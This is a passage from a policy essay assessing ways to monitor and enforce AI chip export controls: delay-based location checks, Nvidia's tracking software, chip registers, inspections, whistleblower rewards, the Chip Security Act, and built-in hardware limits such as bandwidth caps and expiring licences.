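4. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time sets an upper limit on the distance.

greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 in optical fibre. Suppose a server in Singapore checks a chip that should be in Johor, just across the Malaysian border, and the reply arrives 3 milliseconds later. The chip is then at most 450 kilometres away. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, and the round trip would take about 13 milliseconds even in a vacuum, so the reply rules out Hainan and anywhere farther away, such as Shanghai.

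A fast reply proves that a chip is near, but a slow one proves very little about where it is. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be in Shanghai, or in Johor on a congested network.

The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* argues that anyone who interferes with the signal can only add delay, which enlarges the area where the chip might be and so looks suspicious. This holds as long as the chip itself replies, but another device could reply in its place if someone had copied its key. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, therefore propose identifying each chip by its hardware characteristics rather than a stored key. They re-identified up to 100 per cent of the chips they tried, but only in small-scale tests.

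Checks from several servers narrow the location to the area where the circles overlap. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Signals travel through fibre so fast that even this accuracy allows only a third of a millisecond of unexplained delay. Officials could tell Malaysia from China this way, but a circle of that size around a data centre in Johor would also include most of Singapore.

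CSET's estimate is part of the most thorough public assessment so far, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. Feldgoise described it to Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. The team compared in-person, postal and video inspections, inventory software, and several kinds of geolocation, including satellite positioning. It asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and signal timing met all four criteria.

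The team then simulated more than ten million scenarios to compare the costs of inspections and signal timing. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing. This is a strong result, but it could still be wrong if all the scenarios share a wrong assumption. Feldgoise also says that signal timing has serious limitations.

Checking a chip's location by timing messages is cheap partly because data-centre chips are usually already on a network. Mike Borza of the chip-design company Synopsys, quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, says real-time tracking could require extra technology in the chip and maps of wireless hotspots, but an occasional timed message doesn't need either.

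Looking up a chip's internet address is even cheaper, but less reliable. In October 2026, the security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips behind addresses registered in China, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). Lava warned that the traffic could have passed through China while the hardware was somewhere else.

### Silent chips and older stock

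Nvidia introduced its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, as an optional service in December 2025. On 30 November 2026 it announced that "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in AI chips) outside the United States would have to install it, but gave no start date. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026), a Vietnamese report, explains that every Nvidia data-centre chip is given a digital certificate when it is made. The software measures the chip's power use, temperature, configuration and network delay, signs the data with the certificate and sends them to Nvidia.

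Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is about 0.5% of the 20 million AI chips sold by the end of 2025. Megaspeed alone had imported at least 136,000 chips.

A chip that doesn't reply may be switched off in a warehouse, broken, cut off from the internet for security, or in China. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials track a million chips, and smugglers have diverted 1 per cent of them and stopped them from replying. In any given week, 5 per cent of the other chips don't reply either. Of the 59,500 chips that don't reply, only about 17 per cent have been diverted.

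If officials wait three months and only 0.5 per cent of the chips that were not diverted are still silent, the list shrinks to 14,950 chips, of which 67 per cent are diverted. Sending an inspector is then worthwhile, but a developer could have finished the hypothetical ninety-day run in those three months.

A location check based on how promptly a chip replies can show where the chip is, but not who is using it. The B200s that Tencent rented in Japan would have passed every location check. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes the same point about a chip in Singapore, which could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. It also argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale. That argument is weaker now that Nvidia monitors more than 100,000 chips, although most of their owners presumably have no reason to evade monitoring.

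Chips that Nvidia has already sold leave a larger gap. The certificate lets Nvidia extend its software to them, but owners who don't want officials to find their chips have no reason to install it.

### A list to check against

A signal can show that a chip is in Jakarta, but an official also has to know whether it is allowed to be there. For that she needs a register, which would record each chip's serial number, owner and approved site, and every later sale. The register would also show how many chips there are and where, but not who rents them.

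Epoch AI has traced 78 per cent of the world's AI chips to their owners. If every owner outside China registered and nobody in China did, the share would rise to about 94 per cent. This is a best case, since it assumes that smugglers' customers outside China register too.

Private resale is difficult to track, and today's records stop there, because someone who sells servers to a smuggler won't report the sale. The law could hold the last registered owner responsible for a chip until a new owner signs for it, much as some countries do with cars. The seller of the rack that turned up in Shanghai would then have had to explain how it got there, and reporters would not have needed a warranty database. A shell company could still sign for the chips and disappear, so someone has to check that new owners are real.

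A complete register would also be valuable to steal. Companies could use it to learn how much compute their rivals have, and a hostile government could use it to choose which buildings to attack. Barnett and Scher's scenario of mutual sabotage makes the risk of attack a serious worry.

Such data can leak easily. The firm Lava found that nearly 300 organisations had left monitoring software publicly accessible, exposing the models and unique identifiers of more than 12,000 chips. A central register would put the same kind of information about everyone in one place.

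A government can reduce the damage by storing less data. For an export ban, it may need only each chip's serial number, country and responsible company, while the operator keeps the exact address and provides it on request. The Heritage Foundation makes a similar argument for signal timing, which can confirm a location without additional data. Fleet Intelligence collects much more, including power and temperature readings. These might help an investigator judge whether a cluster is busy, but they also give customers better grounds to object.

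### Visits and informants

Physical end-use checks are visits to see whether the buyer has the goods and is using them as promised. An inspector can identify the exact building, count the chips and compare their serial numbers with the paperwork. She may also find a tenant's name on a contract, but she learns little about what the chips are running and nothing about what will happen after she leaves.

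The non-working servers in the Supermicro case show that even the count can be wrong. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have*, which draws on *New York Times* reporting, reports that Nvidia and Supermicro often leave checks to local salespeople, who have a strong incentive to sell. Prosecutors have also accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers. An independent inspector who arrives unannounced would be more likely to catch smuggling, but BIS has very few of them, and CSET's cost comparison suggests using them mainly to follow up leads from signals.

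Informants can answer all four questions, including what the chips run, because some of them work with the chips. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026 and sent to the House of Representatives, would pay them. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that BIS would have 120 days to set up a secure website for tips and would have to begin a formal investigation within 60 days of receiving a credible tip. The bill would also forbid employers from punishing staff who lawfully report violations.

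Under the bill, informants would get between 10 and 30 per cent of the fines collected. A penalty the size of Applied Materials' $252 million settlement would bring a reward of $25 million to $76 million, at no cost to taxpayers. But a front company with no assets pays hardly any fine, so someone who exposed a firm like Hao Global might get almost nothing. The rewards would therefore be largest for tips about large, solvent companies, which are already the easiest to deter.

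Rewards could still do a good deal to expose small smuggling rings. If each person has a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking per year, as assumed earlier, a ring of 20 people has a 10 per cent chance of at least one leak in a year. If rewards doubled each person's chance, the ring's would rise to 18 per cent. But a reward would not protect an informant in China who fears arrest.

None of this gives officials routine evidence of what a cluster is running. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes to supply it by fingerprinting the data that enter and leave the cluster. Inspectors could use the fingerprints to check an operator's account of its work. They would still have to decide which work to allow, and the paper treats undeclared compute as out of scope.

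### The Chip Security Act

Members of both chambers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. The Senate later put the bill into its draft of the annual defence act. On 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to keep it in the final package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century, so the bill will probably become law, but it had not done so yet. In November the Trump administration had not yet endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

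The visibility the Act adds would depend on how the Commerce Department implements it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the draft allows facility inspections, company statements, or location signals. If Commerce accepted company statements, it would learn little more than it does from the assurances it already collects on chip sales to China.

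*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose author disclaims any legal expertise, criticises two other points in the committee's text. The bill permits "periodic" audits, but an owner who knows when the auditor is coming can move the chips beforehand. The bill also gives Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement. If it became law at the end of 2026, Commerce took the full year, and the world's stock of compute kept growing 2.6-fold annually, that stock would go from 33 million H100e in mid-2026 to about 138 million before the requirement began. Many of those chips would never leave the United States, and the Act would cover older ones that owners later re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, but the requirement would not apply to the rest.

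The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Nvidia's mandate for neoclouds is better evidence that tracking is feasible, at least where the owner cooperates.

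Nvidia also says the problem is tiny. A spokesperson put the diversion found in recent court cases at "less than one half of one percent", according to The Vanguard USA. That figure covers only what prosecutors have found, whereas Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling was 3.3 per cent of the world's compute. Huang acknowledged in early December that some chips had reached China, according to a CafeF headline.

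Executives quoted in Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* warn that mandatory tracking would discourage exports of any kind, and trade groups expect Chinese competitors to gain. Some buyers may well distrust a chip with tracking that Washington requires. Beijing summoned Nvidia in mid-2025 over location tracking and other alleged security risks, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). But distrustful buyers need another supplier, and analysts put Huawei's output in 2025 at no more than 4 per cent of American volumes. The executives' warning will be more convincing if Huawei's output rises relative to those volumes.

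Nvidia also objects to "kill switches", features that let someone disable a chip remotely. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the campaign group CAIS Action Fund, replies that the bill forbids them. The passage it quotes only rules out reading the Act as requiring them, which is weaker. Either way, the Act would not give an official who located a smuggled chip in Shanghai the power to turn it off.

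### Limits that travel with the chip

A limit built into a chip would still apply if the chip ended up in Shanghai. Scher and Thiergart think such limits could be strong enough to make locating chips unnecessary, in which case a government could enforce some rules with very little visibility.

One design restricts how many chips can work together. The manufacturer sells chips in fixed sets, and each chip exchanges data quickly within its set but slowly with anything outside it. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* lists fixed sets and bandwidth limits among the possible ways to stop unauthorised training. A set of 64 B200s, equivalent to about 160 H100s, would need fifty years on its own to complete the hypothetical run of 10^26 operations, but it could easily serve a finished model to customers.

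Someone with 200 such sets could try to connect them. Suppose each set must send 2 terabytes of updates after every training step, and the limit is 1 gigabyte per second. Each exchange would take 2,000 seconds, so a run of 100,000 steps would spend more than six years waiting. If DiLoCo-style training cut the traffic a hundredfold at this scale, as it has in smaller tests, the wait would fall to 23 days, and the limit would delay the run without making it impractical.

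A mild version of this limit has already failed. After the October 2022 controls, Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for China with slower connections between chips. These chips still trained models well enough that BIS tightened its threshold a year later.

A limit on connections between chips sorts jobs without anyone knowing who the user is, which is a partial answer to the selection reading, but it sorts them only by size. A university that wants to train a large climate model would run into the limit, while a criminal running a dangerous model on a single set of chips would not.

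Another design gives each chip a licence that expires. The chip works at full speed only while it holds a valid file, signed by the issuer, that permits a certain period or amount of computing. The owner can load the file without connecting the chip to the internet, which is why engineers call this offline licensing. A smuggled chip keeps working until its file runs out. For hidden chips, then,

hypothetical runs still possible = H100s × average days of use left ÷ (32,500 × 90)

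A million hidden H100s that last five years could do about 620 runs. If they needed a new licence every thirty days, and had fifteen days left on average when the issuer cut them off, they could do about five. Those five would also be hard to organise, because no chip could work for more than thirty days after the cutoff.

To decide whose licences to renew, the issuer needs to know something about the owner. A shell company that can obtain renewals can keep smuggled chips running indefinitely. Licences put the burden on the owner to come forward and explain, as the November 2026 rule on rented chips does with data centres. Officials therefore don't need to find the chips, but they must still be able to recognise a false customer.

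As of 2026, these limits are further from use than location checks. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* still lists secure areas on the chip, components that monitor memory traffic and tamper-proof enclosures among "proposed solutions". According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), Foster has announced a bill for 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. Nvidia's chips can already prove their identity, which is a useful start, but it is harder to make a limit that lasts for years when the chip's owner wants to remove it.

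Even if a limit were well designed, a government would still need to know which chips have it. Chips that Huawei designs would not include an American mechanism. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* repeats the allegation that Huawei obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies, and none of those chips would have had a limit that Nvidia designed.

Officials must also know whether the mechanism is intact. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, an Oxford study of whether chip hardware is trustworthy, finds that no single technique protects enough and recommends layering several. A remote check might detect some tampering. To be sure about the rest, inspectors would have to examine at least a sample of chips, which requires knowing where the chips are.

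Finally, the limits would not apply to chips that had already been sold. The 33 million H100e sold by mid-2026 could still perform about a thousand of the hypothetical runs at once until they wore out. The new chips would protect a government against small violators with recent hardware, but it would still have to trace the older chips by other means.

The table compares the tools on the four questions about compute. For the two on-chip limits, it lists what an authority would still need to know.

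| Tool | How many chips? | Where are they? | Who uses them? | What do they run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal timing | Those that reply | Country or region | No | No |
| Chip register | Those that owners declare | Declared site | Owners, not renters | No |
| Physical checks | Those at the sites visited | Exact building | Sometimes, from contracts | Rarely |
| Informant rewards | Sometimes | Sometimes | Often | Sometimes |
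| Fingerprints of cluster data | No | No | No | Evidence from declared clusters |
| Limits on linking chips | Must know how many chips lack the limit | Only for a sample, to check for tampering | Not needed | Not needed |
| Expiring licences | Must know how many chips work without a licence | Only for a sample, to check for tampering | Needed at each renewal | Needed only if the licence restricts use |
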